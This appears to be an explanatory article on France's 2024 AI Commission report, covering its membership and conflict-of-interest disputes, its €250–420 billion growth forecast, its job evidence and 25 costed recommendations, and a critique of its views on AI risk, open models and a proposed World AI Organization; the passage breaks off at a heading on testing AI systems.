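# France's Artificial Intelligence Commission and its 2024 report

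## How the Commission was set up and who sat on it

France's Artificial Intelligence Commission was a panel of fifteen experts that advised the French government on artificial intelligence (AI) between September 2023 and March 2024. Philippe Aghion, an economist who studies innovation, and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure in Paris, led it. On 13 March 2024 they gave President Emmanuel Macron a report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France* ("AI: our ambition for France"), with 25 recommendations that the members estimated would cost about €27 billion over five years.

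The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024) figures in debates on AI risk because it took a side. The official English edition says that "today's AI systems will not lead to the end of humanity", and it treats France's lag behind the United States and China as the danger that calls for urgent action. The British government had convened a summit on the risks of the most advanced AI only four months earlier, and France was preparing to host a later one. The argument about how far to trust the French advice therefore came to include who wrote it and under what instructions.

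### From the Villani report to the committee of 2023

In 2018 Cédric Villani, a mathematician who then sat in the National Assembly, wrote a report on AI for the government, and Macron launched a national strategy to support AI research, training and companies. Aghion put the strategy's public cost at about €3 billion over eight years when he and Bouverot appeared before Parliament on 26 March 2024. According to the record of that hearing by OPECST, the office through which both houses study science and technology, Bouverot praised Villani's work, said that the Commission had consulted him, and argued that France now had to move faster and invest more (*Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot*, 2024).

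The reason for the hurry was ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Bouverot told the parliamentarians that it reached a million users in five days, while Instagram had needed two and a half months. ChatGPT introduced a wide public to generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code. These systems are built on foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. A language model, the kind of foundation model behind ChatGPT, splits a text into small units (tokens), computes a probability for each possible next token from the patterns in its training data, picks one, and repeats the process. The Commission illustrated this with the words "France is a major", which could be followed by "country", "player" or "leader", each with its own probability.

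Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne promised a committee on artificial intelligence at an employers' gathering on 28 August 2023 and installed it on 19 September. The announcement from her office, Hôtel de Matignon's *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité de l'intelligence* (2023), gave the members six months to make concrete proposals for adapting the national strategy. It listed three needs: more training, investment to promote French innovation abroad, and rules suited to each sector to guard against abuses. It mentioned ethics, work, productivity and sovereignty, but not human extinction or loss of control over AI systems, so the members were following Borne's brief when they later wrote mostly about growth and independence.

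Her office called the body the generative AI committee (*comité de l'intelligence artificielle générative*), though the same press release shortened this to "AI committee" in the co-chairs' titles. By March 2024 the members were calling themselves the Artificial Intelligence Commission. In their chapter on method, they use that name for the whole period from September 2023 and don't explain the change. The most likely explanation is that the report covers AI in hospitals, schools and public administration as well as systems that generate content.

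### The fifteen members

The largest group came from companies. Yann LeCun was vice-president and chief AI scientist at Meta, and Joëlle Barral was a scientific director at Google. That spring, Arthur Mensch had founded Mistral, a French start-up that trains foundation models. Bernard Charlès ran Dassault Systèmes, which makes engineering software. Nozha Boujemaa was digital trust officer at the sports retailer Decathlon and co-chaired the AI expert group of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The prime minister's office described Luc Julia only as an expert in generative AI, but he was also chief scientific officer at the carmaker Renault.

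Aghion belonged to a smaller group of researchers, with the computer scientist Gaël Varoquaux and Isabelle Ryl, who directed PRAIRIE, a Paris institute for AI research. Franca Salis-Madinier, the only trade unionist, was a national secretary of CFDT Cadres, the managers' branch of the CFDT union. She handled Europe, digital technology, AI and whistleblower protection there.

Alexandra Bensamoun, a professor at Paris-Saclay who specialises in intellectual property, held the only seat for law and culture. The Ministère de la Culture (2023) formed its own group of five on AI and the arts at the same time, and Bensamoun was to bring its work to the main committee. The group's other members were the economist Antonin Bergeaud, the songwriter Benoît Carré, the entrepreneur Marion Carré and Bruno Patino, president of the television channel Arte.

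The remaining four, including Bouverot, came from public policy and public institutions. Gilles Babinet was president of the Conseil national du numérique, which advises the government on digital matters. Martin Tisné was a co-founder of the Open Government Partnership, which brings governments and civic groups together to promote transparency. Borne's office presented Cédric O as a consultant and former secretary of state for digital affairs.

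### Six months of work

Fifteen rapporteurs assisted the members. In a French commission, rapporteurs prepare the hearings and do much of the drafting. Two of the fifteen, Arno Amabile and Cyprien Canivenc, served as general rapporteurs. Members and rapporteurs met every Friday at the Collège de France, the Paris research institution where Aghion teaches. They held 23 of these plenary sessions in about 25 weeks.

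Besides holding sessions, the Commission took evidence from experts and stakeholders. It counted 600 hearings, while Bouverot told OPECST that it had heard more than 600 people. Her figure is more plausible, because 600 separate hearings would mean about 24 a week. The members also recorded 200 unsolicited approaches. About 7,000 people contributed to a public consultation on Agora, a government app. They were volunteers, so the consultation is weak evidence of what the French population thought.

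The government appointed the members "in a personal capacity", so LeCun did not represent Meta, nor Salis-Madinier the CFDT. The members gave the text their "general approval" and described the report and its recommendations as "a majority consensus", so a member could have opposed a particular recommendation, or a sentence about risk, and still endorsed the report. The chapter on method records no votes or dissents, so an outsider cannot tell from it which passages the fifteen members disagreed about or how narrowly those passages were accepted.

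### The dispute over members' interests

Pause IA, a French campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, objects to the Commission's make-up. It argues that people with a stake in light regulation dominated the Commission, and that the government gave no seat to a specialist in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI from causing serious harm. The claim about members' interests most needs checking in the case of Cédric O.

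O advised the president and prime minister on the digital economy from May 2017, became secretary of state in March 2019 and left the government in May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consulting firm, Nopeunteo, and he advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. Philippe Latombe, chairman of a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence, read out these dates at a hearing, and O, who then testified under oath, did not dispute them (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O*, 2026).

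O was Mistral's public-affairs adviser for about five of the Commission's six months. He and Mensch, both co-founders of Mistral, were two of the Commission's fifteen members. The list that the Hôtel de Matignon sent to the press mentioned O's ministerial past and his consulting but not Mistral, so it showed only Mensch's connection to the company. A Prairie Institute biography describes O as a non-executive co-founder of Mistral and a board member of Artefact, a data and AI consultancy.

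Negotiators were settling the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on AI, in the same months. O told the inquiry that the provisions he had criticised in public entered the text in September 2023, the month he joined the committee. These provisions place duties on developers of models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, whatever the models are for. O wanted the law to govern uses instead, and borrowed Luc Julia's comparison that no regulation covers hammers, but hitting someone with one is illegal.

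The evidence that Cédric O lobbied for Mistral in Brussels is less direct. A member of the Assemblée nationale's law committee complained that a former digital minister had become a shareholder in and adviser to a well-known French AI company and had defended its interests before the European institutions. The member did not name the former minister, but the description matches O.

Pause IA also cites HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) for a three-year ban on O lobbying or holding technology shares. HATVP, which vets former ministers' moves into private business, considered his career plans again in *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2022), five months before he joined Mistral. The complaint in the law committee was that the authority's decisions could seem too permissive, which does not fit well with the idea that O had ignored a clear ban. O's interest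 in Mistral is on record, but these facts do not establish that he broke the rules.

O has answered the suggestion that his financial interest shaped his views. When the inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, remarked that people speak differently for a state and for a company, he replied that his positions had not changed at all. He added that the rules on powerful models posed no problem for a company as well funded as Mistral and did more harm to small newcomers. He also regretted the postponement of the Act's duties for high-risk uses, including AI for children, although his current company sells AI education products to parents and would have to comply. These statements are decent evidence that he is sincere, but a sincere opinion can coincide with a financial interest, and readers of the government's list of members were not told that O had one.

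The French Artificial Intelligence Commission offered a more general defence in its account of its method. The members had set their own programme and reached their conclusions "independently of the executive and legislative powers", and they credited their varied expertise and "open, adversarial discussions" with keeping the work objective and the plan balanced. Bouverot had argued similarly at the launch, praising the members' mix of technological, economic, cultural and regulatory experience. But independence from ministers and Parliament does not make members independent of Google, Meta or Mistral. The chapter mentions no declarations of interest and no rule on when members should withdraw from a discussion. No deputy or senator raised the membership when the co-chairs appeared before OPECST.

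Whether interested members "dominated" the Commission depends on whether one counts members or considers their influence. Six of the fifteen had their main job at a company, and including O because of his stake brings the total to seven, one short of a majority. Only four (LeCun, Barral, Mensch and O) had ties to firms that develop foundation models, which were the most exposed to the disputed part of the EU AI Act. But these four had more influence than their number suggests, because few of the other members could have contradicted LeCun or Mensch on how such models work.

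Their interests differed, however. The Commission warned against the market power of three American cloud companies, including Google, and backed the Act's transparency duty for training data, which binds Mistral as well as its rivals. It also asked for a tax credit for training models and a €10 billion investment fund, both of which stood to benefit a company like Mistral. Those two proposals give more reason to suspect that money influenced the report than the sentence about the end of humanity does.

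Pause IA is right that the Commission had no AI safety specialist. No member held a post in the field, and Boujemaa's work on digital trust came closest. The Commission's chart of its expertise covers five areas, none of which is AI safety: sovereignty and competitiveness; training, research and technology; ethics, society and creation; public service; and international expertise. Each area scores between 22 and 25, apparently the number of people with that expertise among the thirty members and rapporteurs. By contrast, the government gave a seat to a trade unionist, and the culture ministry convened a group for the arts.

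Safety researchers may have been among the 600 witnesses, but only members such as LeCun had a say over the report's wording. He was already one of the best-known opponents of the idea that AI threatens human survival, and he could hold that view without any financial motive. His competence easily justifies his presence. Aghion complained to OPECST that French AI talent like LeCun often goes to work elsewhere, and a panel closed to employees of American companies would have lost some of the people who knew most about the technology. But the Commission could have kept them and also included someone whose job was to argue the other side.

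## The economic case and the 25 recommendations

The investment fund and the tax credit were part of a plan that would cost the state about €5 billion a year. The Commission defended that cost by forecasting that AI could make the French economy €250–420 billion larger in 2034 than it would otherwise be. That gain is about as much as all of French industry adds to GDP.

### How the Commission reached €250–420 billion

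The French Artificial Intelligence Commission assumed that AI would raise productivity about as much as two earlier technologies had. Electricity had raised productivity growth in Europe by 1.3 percentage points a year in the 1920s. Digital technology had raised it in the United States by about 0.8 points a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The Commission expected the French economy to grow by 1.35% a year without AI, so growth would rise to 2.65% if AI matched electricity or 2.15% if it matched digital technology.

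The rest is compound growth over ten years, starting from a French GDP of about €2.7 trillion:

- Without AI, 2.7 × 1.0135¹⁰ gives about €3.09 trillion in 2034.
- With the digital boost, 2.7 × 1.0215¹⁰ gives about €3.34 trillion, or €250 billion more.
- With the electricity boost, 2.7 × 1.0265¹⁰ gives about €3.51 trillion, or €420 billion more.

Aghion gave OPECST a rounder figure of about one extra point of growth a year for ten years. The Commission went further in its summary, writing that French growth could double. Only the electricity case comes close to that, while in the digital case growth rises by about 60%. The English edition also refers once to a gain of €500 billion, which the calculation does not produce.

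This gain is temporary in the sense that growth would return to its old rate once companies had finished adopting AI. France would stay richer than it would have been without AI, but the gap would stop growing. The Commission also expected AI to raise the growth rate permanently if it sped up research, by producing a steady flow of new ideas. It cited AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and GNoME, which proposed 2.2 million new materials that laboratories still have to make and test. The Commission compared such tools to the microscope and judged the size of the effect "impossible to quantify", so the €250–420 billion estimate excludes it.

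### What the estimate takes for granted

The size of the economic gain depends on how soon AI's benefits arrive. The Commission wrote that electricity took some twenty years to raise productivity. Factory owners had arranged their machines around a central drive shaft and gained little until small electric motors let them move each machine to where it was most useful. The Commission expected faster gains from generative AI because it is easy to install and suits a service economy. The members cited video game studios that could now outline a game in two months instead of six. If the same boost began only in 2029, however, the gain by 2034 would shrink to about €125–205 billion.

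The estimate also depends on open competition. The Commission blamed America's slowdown after the digital boom on Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft, which had grown large enough to discourage new companies from entering their markets. It added that these companies dominate AI from the start. If that is right, AI should bring smaller gains than digital technology, which had about ten good years before these companies held back competition. That makes 0.8 points an odd choice for the low end of the range.

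The digital boom used in the calculation is the American one, which the Commission complained France had largely missed. Wealth per head grew by 29% in the United States between 2001 and 2022, and by 14% in France. Even the cautious case therefore assumes that France will do with AI what it failed to do with computers and the internet. The Commission argued that better policy would make the difference, but the forecast doesn't test this. It compares France with AI to France without it, so it doesn't show how much of the gain would come from the €27 billion.

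In a 2024 paper, which they describe in *What AI means for growth and jobs*, Aghion and Simon Bunel, one of the Commission's rapporteurs, also made such a forecast using a different method, from the economist Daron Acemoglu. It estimates how many work tasks AI can take over profitably and how much that would save. This bases the forecast on evidence about AI instead of electricity, though it can miss products and tasks that do not exist yet.

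### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

The United States offers the best early test of the Commission's forecast that AI would raise output per worker, because American companies invested more in AI than French ones and adopted it sooner. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, ran the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy with and without the boom in data centres. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), he estimated that the construction had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. Both effects come from people and companies spending more. Furman called the signs of higher output per worker "debatable and not large".

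Furman said at a seminar in July that AI might have added about half a percentage point to American productivity in total since 2019, the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported. Under the Commission's low case, which starts in 2024, the gain would already have been about 2% by then. But Furman also expected productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to around 2.5% a year, the same one-point increase that Aghion described to Parliament. His explanation for the delay resembles the story of the drive shaft. Perhaps a tenth of companies have worked out how to use AI well, most have hardly started, and some are paying staff to experiment without getting more output yet.

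Other economists are less optimistic. Federal Reserve staff, in work they mostly finished in June 2026, also found small effects on productivity. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, attribute the recent pickup mainly to causes that predate generative AI. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, compared current figures with those of the internet boom, the comparison most relevant to the Commission's low case, and concluded that they look nothing alike. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Yicai that he could find no "AI miracle" in the data for 2024 and 2025.

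This evidence suggests that the boost didn't start in 2024, even in the country best placed to get it. That doesn't refute a forecast for 2034, but by the Commission's calculations a late start would greatly reduce the gain by then. A boost of one percentage point a year is still a reasonable guess for some later decade.

### Jobs

The growth estimate holds employment constant, so the Commission examined jobs separately. AI can destroy jobs by taking over tasks, but it can also create them, because a more productive company can offer better value, sell more and hire. To find out which effect was stronger, the Commission used an annual survey by Insee, the French statistics office. Among companies that had not adopted AI by 2018, it compared the 321 that adopted it by 2020 with the 897 that did not.

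Employment had followed a similar path in both groups beforehand. Afterwards it grew faster in the companies with AI, mostly because they created new jobs. But where companies used AI for administrative management or marketing, employment fell in what French statisticians call intermediate administrative and commercial professions.

Comparing changes in the two groups is much better than noting that companies with AI employ more people, but it cannot rule out that some companies bought AI because they were about to expand anyway. The companies with AI may also have taken customers from their rivals, in which case some of the new jobs replaced jobs elsewhere. The Commission raised this second problem and cited an American study that found higher employment across whole sectors. However, the Commission's French data stop in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

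For generative AI, the Commission relied on other people's research. In one study, customer service staff given an AI assistant became 25% more productive and less likely to quit. The Commission took this as a sign that AI has a positive effect on employment, but this is weak evidence, since lower turnover does not mean that a company needs more staff. It also cited a study of American freelancers, who found less work and earned less after ChatGPT came out.

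The chapter's best-known estimate is that AI could directly replace only 5% of jobs. It comes from the International Labour Organization, whose researchers scored tasks by how likely AI was to take them over. They found that 5.1% of jobs consisted largely of high-scoring tasks, while in 13.4% AI would take over some tasks and help with the rest. But the International Monetary Fund, using a fairly similar method, judged 60% of jobs to be highly exposed to AI, with about half of those at high risk of automation.

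Pause IA accuses the Commission of choosing its evidence selectively. The members did not hide the unwelcome studies, which appear in the chapter. The criticism applies better to their summary, because the opening box gives the 5% figure while the IMF's, about six times as high, appears only in the body of the chapter. The members were also too quick to declare a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrong. It had put 47% of American jobs at risk over "ten to twenty years", and only ten had passed. They also described the task-based figures as an upper limit, arguing that companies will not find it profitable to automate everything they could. That limit holds only for the AI that researchers had in mind in 2023, since a more capable system can do more of the tasks.

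The Commission concluded that AI's overall effect on employment should be positive, but it expected some occupations to shrink sharply or disappear. It also noted that jobs in culture and the media were more exposed than most, and accepted that generative AI was too new to support conclusions about the next few years.

Newer French work supports the first half of its analysis. *How different uses of AI shape labor demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that French companies adopting AI increased both employment and sales, and that employment grew even in occupations other researchers had classed as replaceable. The effect again depended on the type of use. Employment grew where companies used AI for computer security and fell where they used it for administrative processes. However, this study largely extends the Commission's own research, with some of the same people and data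 from 2017–2020. More independent evidence comes from *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms*, a brief based on 75 million job advertisements in France, Belgium, Germany and Luxembourg. Advertisements in occupations exposed to AI increased between 2018 and 2023, though only the last of those years came after ChatGPT's release.

French institutions still treat the question as open. CESE (2025), the assembly that represents employers, unions and associations, heard Aghion and still presented AI's effect on work as a set of controversies. In the 2025–2026 session, deputies invited Bunel and two other economists to a round table, *Effets structurels prévisibles de l’intelligence artificielle sur le marché de l’emploi*, with the question "can one anticipate?" in its title. In the United States, Furman saw disruption among young workers and in particular industries by mid-2026, but not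 across the economy. So far the Commission has been right not to predict mass unemployment, but whether generative AI will add jobs in France as a whole is still unknown.

### The six lines of action

The Commission grouped its main proposals into six lines of action: training, finance, computing power, data, public research and world governance.

The Commission wanted training to start with the general public, through debates and "AI cafés" where people could try the technology. Universities would offer mixed degrees such as AI with biology or law with AI, and every civil servant would take an introductory course. Higher education and schools would get €1.2 billion over five years to teach about AI, compared with €200 million for training people already at work, although the Commission expected AI to change most of their jobs. When a senator asked OPECST's guests about low-skilled workers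 who might lose their jobs, Aghion pointed to Denmark, which combines a flexible labour market with generous retraining.

The Commission wanted to steer French savings towards new technology, for example by changing how the state taxes life insurance. That would take years, so it also proposed a €10 billion "France & AI" fund to invest in AI companies and help older businesses adopt the technology. Aghion told the parliamentarians that €3 billion would come from the state and €7 billion from private investors, mainly large companies, because France has no big American-style pension funds. The companies would also pool some of their data. Alexandre Sabatou, a deputy, asked whether the plan was big enough when OpenAI alone was worth more than €100 billion. Aghion replied that public money was meant to attract private money, as it had when France built its railways. The fund's weak point is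 that it needs large companies to put in more than twice as much as the state.

Computing power means the specialised chips and data centres that developers need to train and run AI models. The Commission proposed a joint European order to secure capacity quickly. To attract new data centres, the state would guarantee a certain level of use and help with permits and electricity connections. The guarantee would reduce the risk for investors, but the public would pay for any guaranteed capacity that went unused.

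The tax credit would go to companies that rented computing power for research and development, provided that the data centre was in France. This would also give operators a reason to build in the country. The Commission's summary includes no condition on who owns the centre, so an American cloud company with a site near Paris could benefit too. That is in tension with the Commission's aim of reducing dependence on such companies.

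The most contentious proposals on data concerned CNIL, the data protection authority. The Commission wanted to add innovation to its mandate, change the make-up of its board and give it more staff and money. Researchers often need permission before they can use health data. Bouverot argued for replacing this step with later checks and holding researchers accountable for what they do. Aghion added that the EU's data protection regulation already largely works this way. Faster access could help medical research, but later checks would not protect patients whose records had already leaked. For books, films and archives, the Commission proposed a platform where rights holders could negotiate with AI developers, as a group if they wished.

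Public researchers would get an "AI exception" from ordinary administrative rules, at first as an experiment. Their institutions would commit to answering requests within a set time, and researchers could earn more and work part-time for companies. The state would also double public resources for AI research. Bouverot presented the exception as a way to keep French scientists from leaving for American companies, whose pay and working conditions French laboratories could not match.

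The sixth line, world governance, included an international AI organisation and a fund for AI in the public interest.

### Where the money would go

These six lines poorly reflect the budget. They omit the second-largest item, better digital systems for public services, and the summary mentions the largest, a European industry for AI chips, only at the end of its passage on computing power. The table gives the largest and smallest of the 25 recommendations by cost. It follows the French original for number 19 because the English edition prints the text of number 18 twice.

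| No. | Purpose | Cost over five years (€ million) | Share of total |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 13 | European semiconductors for AI | 7,700 | 28.1% |
| 9 | Digital systems and AI in public services | 5,500 | 20.1% |
| 12 | Investment in digital companies and business transformation | 3,600 | 13.1% |
| 10 | Health data and AI in care | 3,000 | 10.9% |
| 20 | Use of AI across the economy | 2,600 | 9.5% |
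| 6 | AI in higher education and schools | 1,200 | 4.4% |
| 19 | "AI exception" in public research | 1,025 | 3.7% |
| 11 | AI tools for teaching | 1,000 | 3.6% |
| 14 | Computing power | 1,000 | 3.6% |
| 15 | Personal data, including CNIL reform | 16 | 0.06% |
| 24 | Evaluation of AI systems | 15 | 0.05% |
| 1 | Public debate and awareness | 10 | 0.04% |
| 18 | Attracting talent | 10 | 0.04% |
| 2 | Research on AI and employment | 5 | 0.02% |
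| 23 | National governance of AI | 5 | 0.02% |
| 3, 4, 17, 25 | Social dialogue, open models, transparency of training data, competition | 0 | 0% |

The 25 recommendations add up to €27.4 billion over five years, slightly more than the "€5 billion a year" given in the summary. The first four account for 72% of the total. Each of the others would get less than any of those four, including world AI governance at €300 million.

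A low cost need not mean a low priority. Enforcing competition law costs little compared with making chips, and the growth forecast depends on it more than on most of the expensive items. Still, the €15 million over five years for building up the evaluation of AI systems in France and Europe comes to €3 million a year, and the €5 million for studying employment is a small sum given that the Commission admitted the evidence on that question was limited.

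Sabatou told the co-chairs that Europe made only 6% of the world's semiconductors and that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had spent €7.4 billion on research and development in 2023. The Commission's largest item, €7.7 billion in total, comes to about a fifth of Nvidia's spending per year. Aghion wanted Europe to aim for the next generations of chips, and didn't claim that France could catch up with today's. He thought that only the state could fund investments of that size.

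The co-chairs also had to explain how a heavily indebted country would pay for the plan. Aghion answered that it came to 0.3% of public spending, which would rise by more than €200 billion over five years anyway. The government could fund it, he said, by letting other items grow more slowly, without cutting anything. He distinguished day-to-day spending, where he favoured reforms such as the recent pension reform, from investment that would produce growth and so help repay the debt.

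His argument does not depend on the whole forecast. If the plan secured even a tenth of the lower estimate, France would gain about €25 billion of output in 2034 alone, nearly as much as the whole plan would cost. But that tenth is also an assumption. The case for the chip programme, which faces the strongest foreign competition, is weaker than the case for helping ordinary companies and public services use AI well.

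## What the report says about AI risk

The Commission set aside little money for evaluating AI systems, but wanted France to be able to test the most advanced ones. Its members thought AI was already doing harm that governments should deal with, and that a threat to humanity's survival was still hypothetical. Critics object mainly to how little work the Commission did on that threat.

### Three kinds of risk

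The French Artificial Intelligence Commission titled its chapter on risk "Should we be afraid of AI?" and answered no, though it asked for vigilance. It reported that 68% of French people, 74% of Americans and 79% of Chinese wanted a pause in AI development, and it compared this mood with older fears of trains and electricity. Some people had wrongly believed that the speed of trains would blind passengers, but railways did cause serious accidents, and governments had to respond. The commission wanted a similar response to AI, in proportion to the risks of each use, since a tool in a hospital carries different risks from one that places advertisements.

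The Commission sorted the risks into three groups. One group, imperfection, covers the mistakes that AI systems make because many of them work with probabilities. An American lawyer, for example, did not notice that ChatGPT had given him court cases that never existed. The Commission expected technical progress to remove some of these errors, but not those that come from biased or false training data, so it wanted careful evaluation in areas such as healthcare and policing.

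Malicious use includes cybercrime, disinformation, mass surveillance and biological attacks. The members recalled that robbers had been quick to use getaway cars a century earlier. They saw no sign that AI would permanently favour criminals over the people who protect the public, as long as those people adopted it too. They also did not think generative AI made it easier to produce a physical, chemical or biological weapon than an online search did.

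Systemic risks affect society as a whole. Those in the chapter's chart include the concentration of power, a disrupted labour market, greenhouse gas emissions and a loss of cultural and linguistic diversity. The commission's members worried that a few countries, companies or individuals might control the best systems, and wanted industrial and competition policy to prevent it. The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" more narrowly, for the large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause.

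The groups overlap because imperfection and malicious use are causes of risk, while "systemic" describes its scale. A system that pursued goals its developers never intended doesn't clearly fit any of them, since this would be neither an ordinary mistake nor malicious use. The closest entries on the chart are "systemic accident" and "critical emergent behavior", which the chapter doesn't explain.

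### Extinction and smarter machines

On existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, the Commission wrote that no AI could yet surpass human intelligence in all tasks, let alone threaten humanity's existence. It added that such prospects might never materialise and "cannot constitute the alpha and omega of our approach to AI". But it called for vigilance, and said France should be able to evaluate the most advanced systems and have institutions that could respond to new dangers.

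The claim that AI would not end humanity refers to "today's" systems, those of early 2024. It is true of those systems, but most people who warned of extinction were worried about later ones. They and the Commission disagree about how much to prepare for a danger that does not exist yet. The Commission has a reasonable case for putting other problems first, because fraud and discrimination already harm people. But testing methods and international agreements take years to develop, which is a reason to start early. The Commission applied that reasoning to the economy when it called for immediate action to win a place in markets that had barely formed.

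The commission's members expected AI to become much more capable. In the chapter "Should we prepare for an AI that's smarter than us?", they answered yes. They predicted that models would learn to reason, do mathematics and understand the physical world, and that by the end of the decade AI would probably support people in every task. Robots would take longer, because machines are often bad at what people find easiest. The members expected machines to overtake humans in more and more areas, but gradually. They gave no source for this, only their expectation that personal assistants would keep improving. Gradual progress can still be fast, and a model can cross a dangerous threshold through steady improvement as well as a sudden leap.

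The same chapter describes a bad future in which information bubbles weaken democracy, AI displaces workers and a few companies keep most of the wealth. These problems come from how people use AI and who owns it. The chapter does not discuss whether people could control systems more capable than themselves, which is a serious omission because it is about preparing for such systems.

The Commission also misdescribed the people who disagreed with it. It wrote that 60 experts and celebrities had signed a declaration in spring 2023 calling the prevention of extinction by out-of-control AI a global priority, like preventing pandemics or nuclear war. That closely paraphrases the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. But the footnote cites "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March,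 which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The figure of 60 matches neither text, since more than 350 people had signed the statement when it came out and more than a thousand signed the letter within days.

The mix-up does not affect the Commission's argument. But the report moves straight from "60 AI experts and world-famous personalities" to the fear of trains, which hides how seriously the field's leading researchers disagreed. The statement's signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They also included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Commission member Yann LeCun.

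### The case for open models

An open model has trained parameters that anyone can download. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission treated openness as a matter of degree, since a developer can publish the parameters but withhold the training data, or restrict how others use the model. Meta's Llama 2, for instance, was free for commercial use except in services with more than 700 million users. The Commission noted that Google and OpenAI no longer published their models openly, while Meta and Mistral, which both had people on the Commission, did so in part.

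The Commission gave several reasons to support open models. Outsiders can inspect and improve them, companies can adapt them to other languages and uses, and fewer developers need to spend energy training their own. New companies can also enter the market more easily. The Commission did not want to ban closed models. It asked for legal certainty, so that a volunteer who contributes to an open model is not liable for what a company later does with it. It also asked for public funding for work that no business would pay for, such as adapting models to rare languages.

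The Commission claims that open foundation models pose no significant additional risk compared with closed ones. In the box at the top of the chapter, it goes further and promises the benefits of openness "without causing specific risks". That is too strong even on its own evidence, because it accepts in the same chapter that open models make disinformation cheaper and non-consensual images easier to produce.

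For biological weapons, the members relied on *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of the American research organisation RAND. Teams of researchers played attackers planning a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. Experts found no significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. The experiment did not compare open models with closed ones, so it supports the Commission only indirectly. If no model helps an attacker, it doesn't matter which models are open.

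Once a model does help with misuse, it matters a great deal whether the model is open. A closed model's developer can watch for suspicious requests, block users and repair a weak safeguard, but nobody can recall an open model's parameters after thousands of people have downloaded them. The Commission rightly pointed out that users can get around some closed-model safeguards, but that doesn't make closed models as exposed as open ones.

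The evidence on disinformation has a similar weakness. The Commission wrote that open models cut the cost of producing it by 70%, citing Musser (2023), *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*. Musser calculated that a highly reliable language model, open or not, could save a propagandist at most 70% compared with paying human writers. The Commission then argued that models already circulating on the internet could produce disinformation, so restricting the development of open ones would not reduce the risk. That argument holds for an ability that is already widely available, but not for a new and more dangerous one that a developer can still keep out of circulation.

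Later evidence on biology partly supports the Commission. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. But by September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's risk threshold for non-novel chemical or biological weapons, according to the model's system card. The trial result and Anthropic's decision are compatible because they concern different models, and because a company can decide on precautions before anyone has measured how much a model helps in practice.

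Claude Opus 5.5 is a closed model, but the Commission did not expect the leaders to stay ahead for long, and predicted that many models would match or surpass GPT-4 during 2024. If open models catch up with Opus 5.5 in the same way, people will be able to get similar help without Anthropic's controls. The Commission's claim was therefore reasonable about the models of early 2024, but it should not have served as a general argument for openness. The Commission asked for outside inspection and evaluation of open models, which would help to detect a change, but it never described a level of danger at which a developer should keep a model closed.

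### A World AI Organization

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission counted at least fifty international initiatives on AI, most of them with French participation. It complained that their analyses and recommendations were not binding, and that none of these initiatives had the resources or legitimacy to govern AI. OPECST's report on generative AI compared about ten plans for global AI governance.

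The Commission proposed a treaty to create a World AI Organization, and wanted France to lay the foundations at the AI summit it was due to host. Half of the representatives would come from states and intergovernmental bodies, and half would be individuals from research, private bodies that serve the public interest, companies, and "territories", presumably local and regional governments. The Commission reasoned that only states can sign treaties and apply them at home, but that large companies do much of the research and spread it around the world. It rejected the model used in aviation, where airlines have their own association alongside the United Nations body for states, because a few AI companies would have too much influence in such an association.

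The organisation would set binding standards for AI systems and for how auditors check them. It would also review the state of knowledge, as the IPCC does for climate change, and choose priorities for projects of worldwide benefit. An executive of at most ten people would run it. States and non-state members would each pay half the costs. Companies are likely to be the richest non-state members, so they might pay for much of the body that regulates them. As a safeguard, the report proposed giving the work on standards to a largely autonomous unit with strong guarantees of impartiality.

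The report is less clear about whom the standards would bind. The Commission wanted to start with "a coalition of like-minded countries", but a coalition without the United States would leave out most of the leading developers. The Commission hoped France could be a point of balance between the Americans and the Chinese. The chapter on the standards names no penalty for a country or company that ignored them.

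The CGT, one of France's largest trade union confederations, objected to the plan in a statement at CESE. It wanted governments to strengthen the International Labour Organization instead, so that the ILO could set an international standard on AI at work. The CGT had some reason to be wary, because although the Commission's summary includes trade unions in the new organisation, the detailed chapter does not list them among the groups that would hold seats.

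A separate International Fund for Public Interest AI would spend about €500 million a year on free and open AI services, independent research, and innovation in areas such as health and the environment. The main reason for keeping it separate was to avoid a conflict of interest between writing rules and funding projects. The fund would also need staff who can assess projects financially, and it would depend on donors instead of membership fees. France could not have sustained the fund alone, because the €300 million that the Commission set aside for all AI diplomacy over five years would cover at most 12% of the fund's spending in that time.

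Under the "1% AI" scheme, everyone investing heavily in computing power would commit to offering 1% of it to developing countries. The scheme aimed to let these countries use AI for the common good without first building expensive data centres. The Commission did not specify who would count as a heavy investor or what would happen to those who refused.

### Who should test AI systems

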